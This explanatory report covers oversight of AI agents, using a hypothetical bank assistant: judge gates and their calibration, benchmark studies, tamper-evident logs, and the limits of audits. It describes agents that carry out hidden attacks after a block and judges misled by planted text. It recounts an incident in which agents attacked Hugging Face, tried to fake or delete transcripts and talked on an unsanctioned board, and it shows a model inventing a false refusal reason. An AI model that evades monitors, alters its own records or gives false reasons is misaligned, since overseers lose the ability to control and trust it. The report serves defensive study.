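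Finally, the formal rule has to match what its writers meant. Schneider's policy against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, including those deep in the system. At the bank, a rule that covers only email would miss applicant data in a calendar invitation or in the name of a shared file. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, testing it on scenarios and trying out a prototype, then comparing the results with the original intention. The bank's staff could try to get a payslip out by every route they can think of, although an agent might still find one they had missed.

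## How well do runtime checks work when they can be wrong?

The bank's fifth rule forbids misleading or degrading letters, and the gate needs a judge to apply it. A judge can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a violation that the gate allows, such as a letter with a degrading remark about an applicant's income. A *false block* is a compliant action that the gate stops, such as a blunt but fair refusal letter. With a given judge, the bank can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

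### Choosing a threshold

Many judges return a score, and the gate holds a letter for review if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the assistant writes 200 letters a day, of which 2%, or four on average, are degrading. An invented judge that scores letters from 0 to 100 might perform like this:

| Hold letters scoring at least | Degrading letters missed | Acceptable letters held | Acceptable letters held per day | Chance of a miss on a given day |
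|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 2% | 4 | 55% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% | 20 | 18% |
| 20 | 1% | 40% | 78 | 4% |

At the middle threshold, employees would review about 23 held letters a day, and about four of them would be degrading. Most of the held letters would be false blocks because acceptable letters are much more common than degrading ones.

Ray shows that once a judge has reduced each letter to a score, each miss rate has a lowest false-block rate that a rule using only the score can achieve. The bank can choose which miss rate to accept, but to lower the false-block rate further at that miss rate, it needs a judge that separates the letters better or has more information.

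One option is to add a second judge and hold a letter if either judge objects. If each judge misses 5% of degrading letters and objects to 10% of acceptable ones, the combined miss rate is between 0 and 5%, and the false-block rate is between 10% and 20%. The miss rate stays at 5% if both judges overlook the same letters.

Extra information helps a judge model only if the model can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with one call in each pair prompted by the user and the other by an untrusted source. The judges saw where each instruction came from. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the call prompted by the untrusted source as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and scored the two calls the same in the rest. A half-billion-parameter model scored the two calls the same in every pair.

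### How misses add up

A small miss rate can still produce frequent violations if the system acts often. Let *q* be the share of actions that are violations, *b* the share of violations that the judge misses, and *H* the number of actions. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is:

1 − (1 − *qb*)^*H*

At the bank's middle threshold, *q* = 2%, *b* = 5% and *H* = 200, so the chance of sending at least one degrading letter in a day is about 18%. Without a gate, it would be about 98%. Even with the judge, the bank would still send about 50 degrading letters over 250 working days. Bringing the daily chance down to 1% would require a judge that misses only about 0.25% of degrading letters.

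Errors in real letters are not independent. If the assistant starts using a condescending phrase that the judge doesn't detect, the gate may miss it in every letter that day. The chance of at least one miss in a day can't exceed the average number of misses per day, which is *Hqb*, or 0.2. The daily risk is therefore at most 20% however the errors cluster, as long as the two average rates are right. Clustering still affects the harm, because one bad day could involve dozens of applicants.

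The formula also assumes that a block does not affect what the assistant does next, which may not be true of an agent that can try again.

### Conformal calibration

The figures above are useful only if the bank knows its judge's miss rate. *Conformal calibration* uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target. It doesn't require the judge's scores to be accurate probabilities. For degrading letters, the method has four steps:

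1. Collect *n* letters that people have labelled as degrading.
2. Have the judge score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the largest acceptable miss rate, *t*, and calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × *t*, rounded down.
4. Use the *k*th lowest score as the threshold, and hold every letter that scores at least that much. If *k* is zero, hold every letter.

With 99 examples and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If the assistant writes another degrading letter that resembles the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. The gate misses the letter only if its score falls in one of the lowest five positions, which has a probability of 5%.

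Here, "resembles" means *exchangeable*. The new violations and the examples must be like draws from the same pool, so that their order carries no information. The certificate is then valid for any judge, although a poor judge will need a low threshold and cause many false blocks.

The certificate's 5% limit applies to the miss rate averaged over possible sets of examples as well as future letters, so a bank with an unlucky set could have a higher miss rate. The rate is also averaged over all degrading letters, so the gate could miss most of those that mock an applicant's accent and still meet the target if such letters are rare. The certificate sets no limit on false blocks.

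Limiting the chance of a miss over a whole day requires much more data. Ray's basic method divides the acceptable risk by the number of actions. If the bank wants at most a 5% chance of any miss among 200 letters, each degrading letter may have at most a 0.025% chance of getting through. Step 3 then needs at least 3,999 examples to give a usable threshold.

That calculation allows for every letter being degrading. If the bank could be sure that no more than 2% of letters were degrading, it could accept a miss rate of 1.25%, and 79 examples would be enough. The bank could also use whole days as the examples. In principle, 19 days could be enough for a 5% target, but someone would have to label all 3,800 letters, and the days would have to be comparable with future ones.

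### When the certificate no longer applies

If the bank replaces the language model that drafts its letters, new violations may no longer resemble the examples. The old model's degrading letters may have been openly rude, while the new model's are polite but condescending. The judge may give these letters low scores even though it scored the rude ones high, so the threshold's miss rate is no longer known. Retraining the judge also makes the miss rate uncertain, because it changes the scores.

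A change in the applicants can do the same. If the bank starts lending to students, the assistant will write about parents' income and unfinished degrees, subjects that hardly appear in the examples. Ray lists such shifts among the threats to the certificate. Text planted in the material a judge reads can also mislead it into passing a violation.

The bank would then have to calibrate again. At four degrading letters a day, collecting 99 new examples would take about 25 working days if employees read every letter. During that time the bank would have no certificate for the new model.

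An exact rule outside the model, such as the daily limit, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on new cases resembling old ones.

### Twenty-three judges on 132 items

To measure the practical downsides of calibration, Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks also used to test Progent and FORGE. Of the instructions, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were an attacker's goals. The judges included small open models, large commercial ones and a dedicated safety classifier.

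At a target miss rate of 5%, calibration made every judge block everything, which meets the target but makes the gate impractical. This happened because there were too few examples. Each calibration used half of the data, which contained only about 17 or 18 violations, and 18 examples give *k* = 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero.

With a target miss rate of 10%, Ray's reference judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of violations and blocked 78% of legitimate requests. At those rates, the bank would hold about 157 of the day's 200 letters. With a target of 20%, the judge's measured miss rate was 13.8%, but there were too few data to rule out a true rate as high as 26.4%.

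These results probably understate how well a judge could perform in deployment, because the judges saw only a line of instruction, such as a request to send money, without the conversation that might reveal where it came from. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, Ray found that a model with 7 billion parameters had a miss rate of about 6% and blocked only 3% of legitimate calls.

The difference also means that a judge's accuracy on one kind of violation does little to predict its accuracy on another. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that developers use to detect harmful content, missed 15% of violations on the 60 tool calls and 46% on AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. On two further benchmarks, a judge with 8 billion parameters separated violations from legitimate tasks less well than one with 3 billion, so size isn't a reliable guide either. The bank would therefore have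 to test a judge on its own letters.

### When a blocked agent tries something else

A test on fixed items can't reveal how an agent responds to a block. Ray therefore also placed gates inside a running agent, a small open model that worked through AgentDojo's tasks while attackers' instructions lay hidden in the data. The agent attempted the same 949 combinations of task and attack without a gate and with each of two gates:

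| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but much of its blocking prevented none. In the 560 episodes set in an office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The light gate's reduction from 45 attacks to 30 was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between task types.

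A gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also have stopped many attacks, so these totals don't show how much the judge's scores contributed. The agent was also weak, completing only a quarter of its tasks without interference. A stronger agent might lose less from a block by finding another way to finish the task, but it might also find another way to break the rule.

In a separate run of 389 paired episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and five succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the five to the gate's effect on the agent: after a block, the agent tried something different and ended up carrying out an attack it had avoided without the gate. That is plausible, but chance may account for some of the five. With no gate, the agent fell for 45 attacks on the same 389 combinations in the earlier run and 38 in this one, so its behaviour varies between runs even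 under the same conditions.

Developers have to test the agent and the gate together, and the reason doesn't depend on those five cases. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges make the same errors. When a gate blocks the first action, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Developers can't detect this difference by testing the systems without a gate.

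When a system tries again after a block, the gate can use the blocked proposal's score to help assess the new one. In a small model that Ray analysed, a second proposal after a block always gets the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal scored high and 2% if it scored low. With the risk of a violation held at 5%, a gate that also used the first score blocked an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score. At the bank, a mild letter written after an insulting one was blocked therefore deserves closer attention than the same letter written at the first attempt.

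### Two studies of gates on one benchmark

Two studies from 2026 tested gates on tau2-bench, and only one found a clear benefit. In this benchmark, simulated customers ask an agent to change bookings or orders. The agent has a written policy and tools that alter a database, and sometimes it should refuse the request.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks, in which the tools carry out any well-formed command, even one that the policy forbids. An agent can cancel an ineligible booking, receive no error and tell the customer that all went well. In runs without gates, 78% of failures left incorrect data in the database and produced no error.

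The researchers wrote four gates in ordinary code. Before the agent changed anything, the gates checked the database to see whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the number of passengers stayed the same, and whether the agent had read the record it was about to change. If a gate blocked a change, the agent received the reason and could try again.

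With gates, an agent using GPT-4o mini succeeded in 105 of 250 runs (42.0%), up from 74 (29.6%) without them. In a repeat with three times as many runs, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate had blocked something. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

However, checks written in code can also be wrong. The cancellation gate blocked 161 commands, all correctly, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were false. The baggage gate applied its rule consistently, but the rule was usually wrong for the cases it blocked.

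Some blocked agents also failed to recover. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted solution and failed all five attempts. The gate prevented the forbidden change, but the customer still didn't get the right result.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations with airline and retail customers, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as agents. Without gates, the agents made a change when they should have made none in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Im compared these results with those from a full set of gates, which could send a proposed change back twice before blocking it and ending the conversation.

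The gates produced no statistically significant improvement. For GPT-4.1 on airline tasks, nine forbidden changes disappeared and nine new ones appeared. For GPT-4.1 mini, 11 disappeared and four appeared, which suggests a benefit but could be due to chance. In retail, GPT-4.1 lost 17 correct outcomes and gained four, which was also not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The designs differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

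| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| What decides | Fixed code | A language model |
| What it reads | The database and the proposed command | The policy and a shortened record of the conversation |
| After repeated refusals | The agent can continue | The gate ends the conversation |
| Main measure | Tasks completed correctly | Forbidden changes, and whether a change occurred when it should have |
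| Airline runs per agent and condition | 250, then 750 | 150 |

The most likely explanation is that Im's gates received incomplete evidence, because each message was cut to its first 800 characters. In one retail conversation, the gate rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of the database's reply. In another conversation, the shortened record left out the part where the customer proved her identity, and the gate rejected her requests as unauthenticated.

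Im did not repeat the experiment with repaired gates, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect explains the retail losses better than the airline result, because only 27.5% of the airline database's replies exceeded 800 characters, compared with 59.4% in retail. The airline comparison also had fewer runs, so a moderate benefit may have gone undetected.

The two studies largely agree on retail. Reddy and colleagues also tested gates on eight retail tasks, and successes fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64. Retail tools already reject many forbidden commands, so a gate has little left to prevent but still has many chances to make mistakes.

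Reddy and colleagues' result also has weaknesses. They tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for, and did not check whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. Part of the gain may also have come from the explanation that came with each refusal.

Another experiment compared code and a judge within a single gate. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports one run of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

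| Check before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Send every change back once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Judge only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |

This supports the view that exact facts from the database accounted for most of the effect, although with about 50 tasks the smaller differences could be due to chance. Simply asking GPT-4.1 to reconsider did not help. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, reconsidering every change improved consistency as much as the full gate did. The judge's verdicts may therefore matter for GPT-4.1, while gpt-oss-120b may benefit from the second attempt itself.

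The same project found errors that neither code nor a better threshold would catch. Of 101 incorrect changes in its development data, 42 broke none of the rules that the judge had to check. Those rules covered the airline's policy, and in these cases the agent had done something that the policy allowed but the customer had not asked for.

### Who checks the gate's decisions?

A miss rate means little unless someone can establish which actions were violations. A benchmark such as tau2-bench specifies the state the database should be in at the end of a task. A bank has no comparable answer key for its letters, so it might use a second language model to review the ones the runtime check allowed.

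Im tested this kind of review by having GPT-4.1 mini judge transcripts and comparing its verdicts with the answer key. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the key on only 56.2% of conversations. Most of the disagreements were over conversations that ended politely after the agent had done the wrong thing.

Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. They identified 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 in which it had done everything correctly. With the full transcripts, the reviewers performed as follows:

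| Reviewer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| A simple rule | 0 | 2 |

Once it had the policy, the strongest model caught every bad conversation, but it also rejected most of the good ones. The simple rule compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. It did better on these cases because it had part of the answer key, but it could not detect when a required change had the wrong content.

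A company that measured its gate with GPT-4.1 mini could conclude that the gate made no difference, because preventing forbidden changes hardly affects the score if the reviewer would have passed them anyway.

The human labels were uncertain too. At first, the two labelers, Im and a colleague, agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy. After they settled on a narrower criterion, agreement rose to 74%. "Degrading" is at least as open to dispute as an airline's refund policy. Before the bank can calibrate a judge, its employees have to agree on which example letters are degrading, and the certificate will reflect whatever they decide.

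## How does a distributed, tamper-evident log work?

The bank might avoid a fine by deleting the log entry for a degrading letter. Cryptography lets other people detect the deletion if they hold evidence that the bank can't change, but it can't prevent the bank from deleting the entry on its own computers.

### A chain of hashes

A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash, or to recover the data from a hash except by guessing it and checking.

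To build a *hash chain*, the bank includes the previous entry's hash when it calculates each new one. If *x*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, then:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ)

Suppose the assistant makes eight decisions, and the bank later wants to change the third from a refusal to an approval. Changing *x*₃ changes *h*₃, but entry 4 still contains the old *h*₃, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch.

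The bank can remove the mismatch by recalculating *h*₃ to *h*₈, which takes a computer less than a millisecond. The new chain is as consistent as the original. Signing each entry doesn't help, because the bank holds the signing key and can sign the new entries. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) links an AI agent's actions in this way and explicitly assumes that the recorder's key stays with a trusted party.

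The bank loses this freedom once someone else holds a single hash. If it signed *h*₈ and sent it to a consumer association at noon, the altered chain will end in a different value. The association can then show that the bank changed something in the eight entries, although it can't tell from the hash alone which entry was changed.

### Protecting entries from an intruder

Early research on secure logs dealt mainly with intruders, who often want to erase evidence of their break-in. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining *forward integrity*, which means that earlier entries stay protected even if an attacker captures the machine and its current secret key.

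Schneier and Kelsey achieved this with a key that keeps changing:

1. The machine shares a starting key, *A*₀, with a trusted server elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to calculate a tag over the chain so far. Only someone with that key can produce a valid tag.
3. The machine replaces the key with its hash, *A*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*A*ᵢ), and erases the old key.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for the next entry. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or produce valid tags for altered entries. The server can calculate every key from *A*₀ and check every tag. The machine also derives a separate encryption key for each entry, so the server can, for example, let an auditor read refusals without being able to change them.

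Ma and Tsudik found a weakness in this scheme. An intruder can delete the newest entries, which are most likely to record the break-in, and a server without the expected number of entries can't detect the deletion. They fix this by merging each new tag into a single running tag and erasing the individual ones. To remove the last ten entries without detection, the intruder would need the running tag from ten entries earlier, which the machine has already erased.

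These methods assume that the machine followed the protocol before the break-in. A bank that planned to rewrite its own log could keep a copy of *A*₀.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the operator might be dishonest from the start and would have to prove its good behaviour to auditors. A hash chain makes such proofs long, because an auditor has to go through every entry between the one in question and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach used a *Merkle tree* instead, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, remains. For the assistant's eight decisions, it looks like this:

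```
                  root
             /            \
        H1234              H5678
       /     \            /     \
     H12     H34        H56     H78
    /  \     /  \       /  \    /  \
   H1  H2   H3  H4     H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H3 is the hash of the third decision, H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 together, and so on. A change to any decision changes every hash above it, including the root. The bank signs the root and the number of entries, and publishes them as a summary of the whole log.

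The applicant whose refusal is decision 3 can now check that the log contains it. She calculates H3 from her own copy of the entry, and the bank supplies three more hashes:

| The bank supplies | The applicant calculates |
|---|---|
| H4 | H34, from H3 and H4 |
| H12 | H1234, from H12 and H34 |
| H5678 | The root, from H1234 and H5678 |

If her result matches the signed root, the refusal is in the log. This check uses an *inclusion proof*, which she receives without seeing anyone else's decision. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned proofs of about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain could require 800 megabytes.

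The bank can also prove that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose it signed a summary after six decisions, when the root combined H1234 with H56. After eight decisions, it gives an auditor H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor combines the first two and checks the result against the old root, then uses all three to calculate the new root. If both match, the first six decisions are the same in both logs.

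Extra information in the tree can make searches verifiable. If every node also stores the largest loan amount beneath it, an auditor can ask the bank for all loans above 10,000 euros. The bank may leave out a branch only if its largest amount is 10,000 euros or less, so the auditor can confirm that the list contains every loan in the log above that amount.

A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows nobody will audit certain summaries, it can safely tamper with the entries they cover. But auditors don't have to check every summary. If they examine a random 5%, an operator that tampers with 100 summaries has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection.

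### When the operator keeps two logs

A dishonest bank could keep two logs, showing the applicant one that contains the refusal and the regulator one that omits it. Each log would pass every check described so far. To detect this *split view*, someone has to compare the signed roots that different people have received.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested which mechanisms detect which kinds of tampering. Their recorder for AI agents chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100, and can write a hash for each batch to a public blockchain. They tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions:

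| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The 100% figures for the Merkle tree offer limited reassurance, because an operator can edit an entry and recalculate all the hashes. This creates a second version of the log, which only the public record exposed.

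### Witnesses, joint ledgers and public blockchains

The simplest way to prevent split views is to have independent witnesses countersign each summary. A witness keeps the last summary it signed and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the new log extends the old one. It doesn't need to read the entries, and Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* notes that witnesses leave checking the content to other reviewers.

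People who rely on the log can require signatures from at least *N* of *M* witnesses, a rule that the specification *tlog cosignature* describes as a defence against split views. Two conflicting versions would need 2*N* signatures between them. Since an honest witness signs only one version, the number of witnesses who must collude with the bank is at least:

2*N* − *M*

If three of five witnesses must sign a summary, the bank needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting versions of the log confirmed. It shows one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to the other two, and the dishonest witness signs both. Requiring four of five signatures raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed to three, but then the bank can't get a summary confirmed if two witnesses are offline.

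Everyone also has to rely on the same group of witnesses. Contributors to Sigsum (2022), a project that develops such logs, pointed out that a countersignature shows only that the witness has not seen a conflicting version, so if the applicant and the regulator trust entirely different sets of witnesses, the operator can show each set a different log. The regulator could avoid this by publishing a single list of witnesses for all banks.

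Witnessing takes little storage or computation because a witness stores one summary per log and checks a short proof. Confirmation requires one exchange with each witness, which normally takes seconds. The bank wouldn't have to write the software either, because compatible tools and publicly available infrastructure already exist, according to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda. It is harder to find organisations that are independent of the bank and willing to run the service for years.

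A second option is a ledger that known organisations run jointly, often called a permissioned blockchain. The bank, the regulator, a consumer association and an audit firm might each keep a full copy and vote on every addition. Common voting methods remain reliable as long as fewer than a third of the members are dishonest. With four members, each addition needs three votes, so two members would have to collude to approve conflicting versions. Votes usually take seconds, but every member has to maintain a server, and the group has to agree on who may join and who pays.

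The members that keep copies of the log may be less independent than they appear. If one cloud provider's administrator controls all four servers, that person could rewrite every copy. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, raises the same concern about splitting a signing key among several parties, because all the parts may still be stored in one compromised environment.

The third option, *anchoring*, uses a public blockchain, a ledger that many unrelated computers maintain and anyone can read. The bank periodically pays a fee to write its latest root there. To rewrite the anchored history, the bank would need the help of many *validators*, participants who confirm new blocks and put up a deposit, or stake, as security. On Ethereum, for example, validators holding at least a third of the total stake would have to approve two conflicting histories, and they could lose their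 deposits for doing so.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work of 100 anchors on a test network and estimated the fees for recording 100,000 actions. They compared Ethereum itself with a *layer 2* network, which processes transactions in batches and settles them on Ethereum:

| Actions per anchor | Time between anchors, at one action per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
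|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These figures depend on assumed fees and an assumed price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, both of which fluctuate. At the same prices, a bank that anchored once an hour would pay about $165 a day on Ethereum or six cents on layer 2. A single company often decides the order of transactions on layer 2 and could delay an anchor, but users can usually get around this by submitting the transaction through Ethereum.

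Until the next anchor is final, the bank can rewrite recent entries. Ethereum has typically taken about 15 minutes to finalize a block, so very frequent anchoring there would shorten this period less than the table suggests.

| | Who must collude with the operator | Main cost | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | At least 2*N* − *M* witnesses | Finding and keeping independent witnesses | Usually seconds |
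| Joint ledger | Typically more than a third of members, including the operator if it is one | Servers and joint management | Usually seconds |
| Public blockchain | On Ethereum, validators with at least a third of the stake | A fee for each anchor | The wait for the next anchor, plus about 15 minutes on Ethereum |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is worth its cost when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral intermediary, as could happen when one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result harms someone. They accept that a witnessed log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

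Even with a public blockchain, a verifier has to know beforehand which account belongs to the bank, or the bank could anchor a second log from another account. Someone also has to notice if anchors stop arriving, because the bank could delay one while it edits the entries. For an operator with a known regulator, witnesses therefore seem the better choice, perhaps with a daily anchor to guard against collusion among the witnesses.

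### Confidentiality and erasure

In all of these arrangements, the bank needs to share only *commitments*, values such as hashes that fix the content of its applicants' files without revealing it. Publishing the entries themselves would expose applicants' salaries and debts to every member of a joint ledger, or to everyone on a public blockchain. It would also make those details practically impossible to remove, because the parties who hold the copies are supposed to prevent the bank from changing them.

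Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that hashing doesn't keep guessable fields confidential. If an entry says only "application 4471: refused", an outsider with its hash can hash both the "approved" and "refused" versions and see which one matches. The bank can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Anchors can also reveal how busy the assistant is if the bank writes one after every 100 actions.

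The Flight Recorder encrypts the full entries and stores them separately from the hashes. It derives a key for each batch from a master key, and a key for each entry from its batch key. An auditor who investigates three refusals out of a thousand decisions can receive the keys for those three entries and read only them. However, releasing a batch key under a court order would expose all the entries in that batch.

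EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, though a bank may be legally required to keep certain records. If an applicant's erasure request succeeds, the bank can delete the entry and its random number but keep the hash. The rest of the Merkle tree still works because the calculation needs only the hash.

The bank could also destroy the decryption key. In the Flight Recorder, however, anyone with the batch key can recreate the key for a single entry, so the bank would have to destroy the batch key. That would make the other entries in the batch unreadable too, unless the bank had first encrypted them again under a new key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this would satisfy the law, since that may depend on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details, such as timestamps, can be linked to a person. Brömme also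 leaves the question of deletion duties open.

Erasure also removes evidence, and a bank might use privacy as an excuse to delete an embarrassing letter. Crosby and Wallach offer a partial remedy. The bank could mark entries that it must keep, such as those involved in a complaint, and carry the marks up the tree as it would the largest loan amount. When it deletes a branch, it can prove that the branch contained no marked entries. This works only if someone marked the right entries when they were logged.

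### Recording an action before a crash

A log can also lose entries by accident. Suppose the gate approves an email and the mail server sends it while the log entry is still in the computer's temporary memory. If the power fails then, the applicant will have an email that the bank has no record of.

Beshane, an independent researcher, measured the cost of avoiding this. His prototype gives the caller a signed receipt for each decision, which states whether the record has reached permanent storage. He compared three settings on one computer with four simultaneous workers:

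| Setting | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Check the policy only | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Sign and write the record without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Wait until the disk confirms the record | 16 ms | about 242 |

The delay comes partly from queueing, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The delay was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and about 32 with eight, while the number of decisions per second hardly changed. A bank that sends 200 letters a day would not notice such delays and should always wait for each record to be written to disk. A system that makes thousands of decisions a second would need a faster design or have to accept that a crash could erase some records.

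Even if the computer waits until the record is stored, it may crash before sending the email. The log then contains an approval for an email that nobody received, so the bank needs a second entry for the result. It also needs a safe way to try again. In Beshane's prototype, a repeated request returns the original decision without creating another record.

Beshane acknowledges that the performance claims in his earlier paper on the system could not be reproduced with the software he released. For the new study, he set the main test conditions in advance and published a narrower set of claims. These claims cover a crash on one machine, but not the loss of its disk. The holder of the signing key can still create a second version of the log unless outside witnesses compare summaries.

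The Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to record an action, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Such a short delay suggests that the recorder did not wait for the write to disk to finish. About one action in 100 took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also had to close a batch and prepare its anchor. The workload was mostly artificial, with only 38 events from real runs of a coding agent.

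Brömme, also an independent researcher, proposes a similar design in a draft position paper but has not tested it. While AI agents work, the design would send commitments to a system outside their reach. He was responding to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators of that incident documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete parts of their transcripts.

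Before hashing an entry, his design converts it to a standard format. Otherwise one program might write a loan amount as "5000" and another as "5000.00", and the different hashes would look like tampering. The system anchors important events, such as human approvals and data transfers, immediately and anchors routine messages in batches.

Brömme also cautions that an anchor's time shows only that a record existed by then. Suppose the bank pays out a large loan at 14:30 and anchors the employee's sign-off at 15:00. The anchor can't show that the employee signed before the payment. To prove that, the bank would have to anchor the sign-off first and hold the payment until the anchor was confirmed.

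## What can an intact log prove?

Imagine that the bank's log passes every cryptographic check. The hashes match, independent witnesses have countersigned each summary, and an applicant has confirmed that the log contains her refusal. It would be easy to conclude that the assistant treated her properly, but that conclusion rests on four separate claims:

- *Integrity*: nobody has altered or removed an entry since the bank logged it.
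- *Truth*: the entry describes what happened.
- *Completeness*: every relevant action has an entry.
- *Compliance*: the recorded conduct followed the rules.

Cryptography can prove only that a log entry has not changed since an outsider received a summary covering it. The entry may still be false, because a hash can be computed for any text the bank enters.

### A false reason in a perfect log

Suppose the credit model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode. The language model that drafts the letters receives her file and the decision, but nothing about how the credit model reached it. It writes a plausible reason, that her income is too low. The gate releases the letter because an explanation is attached, and the log records the full text. Later checks will confirm that nobody has changed the entry, even though the reason it contains is false.

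An auditor could find the error by rerunning the decision with the same version of the credit model and a higher income. If the model still refuses her at twice her income, low income alone can't explain the refusal. This test is possible only if the bank kept the model and all of its inputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists complete inputs among the records investigators need, along with the model's reasoning traces, planned actions and outputs. An auditor should treat a reasoning trace with the same caution as the letter, because the model wrote both.

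### Actions that never reach the log

A log can also mislead even when all its entries are true. If the gate records only emails, and the assistant shares an applicant's file through a link in a calendar invitation, the log will have no entry for it. The bank can use a Merkle tree to prove that it hasn't removed any entries, but not that it logged every action.

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A log limited to the agents' approved channels would have contained none of that traffic, however well the operator protected it.

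One remedy is to record actions at a point they all have to pass through. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, is designed to capture what crossed the network, which may be more than the developers of an agent's software decided to log. Another remedy is to compare independent counts. If the bank's mail server delivered 203 messages on a day when the log contains 200, three are missing from the log. This comparison can reveal gaps only in channels that someone thought to count.

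Contracts can create gaps too. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which customer data isn't stored by default. If the bank had such an agreement and kept no copies of its own, nobody could later establish what input the language model had received before it wrote a letter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that a full investigation may then be impossible.

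### Five conditions for a verdict

Even a true and complete log may not settle whether the assistant complied. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. They write the verdict as:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding that it complied or didn't, *r* whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* the protection on the evidence. Each part depends on a different condition:

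| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | How the bank's log might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened | It shows that the assistant queried the customer database, but not the query or the result |
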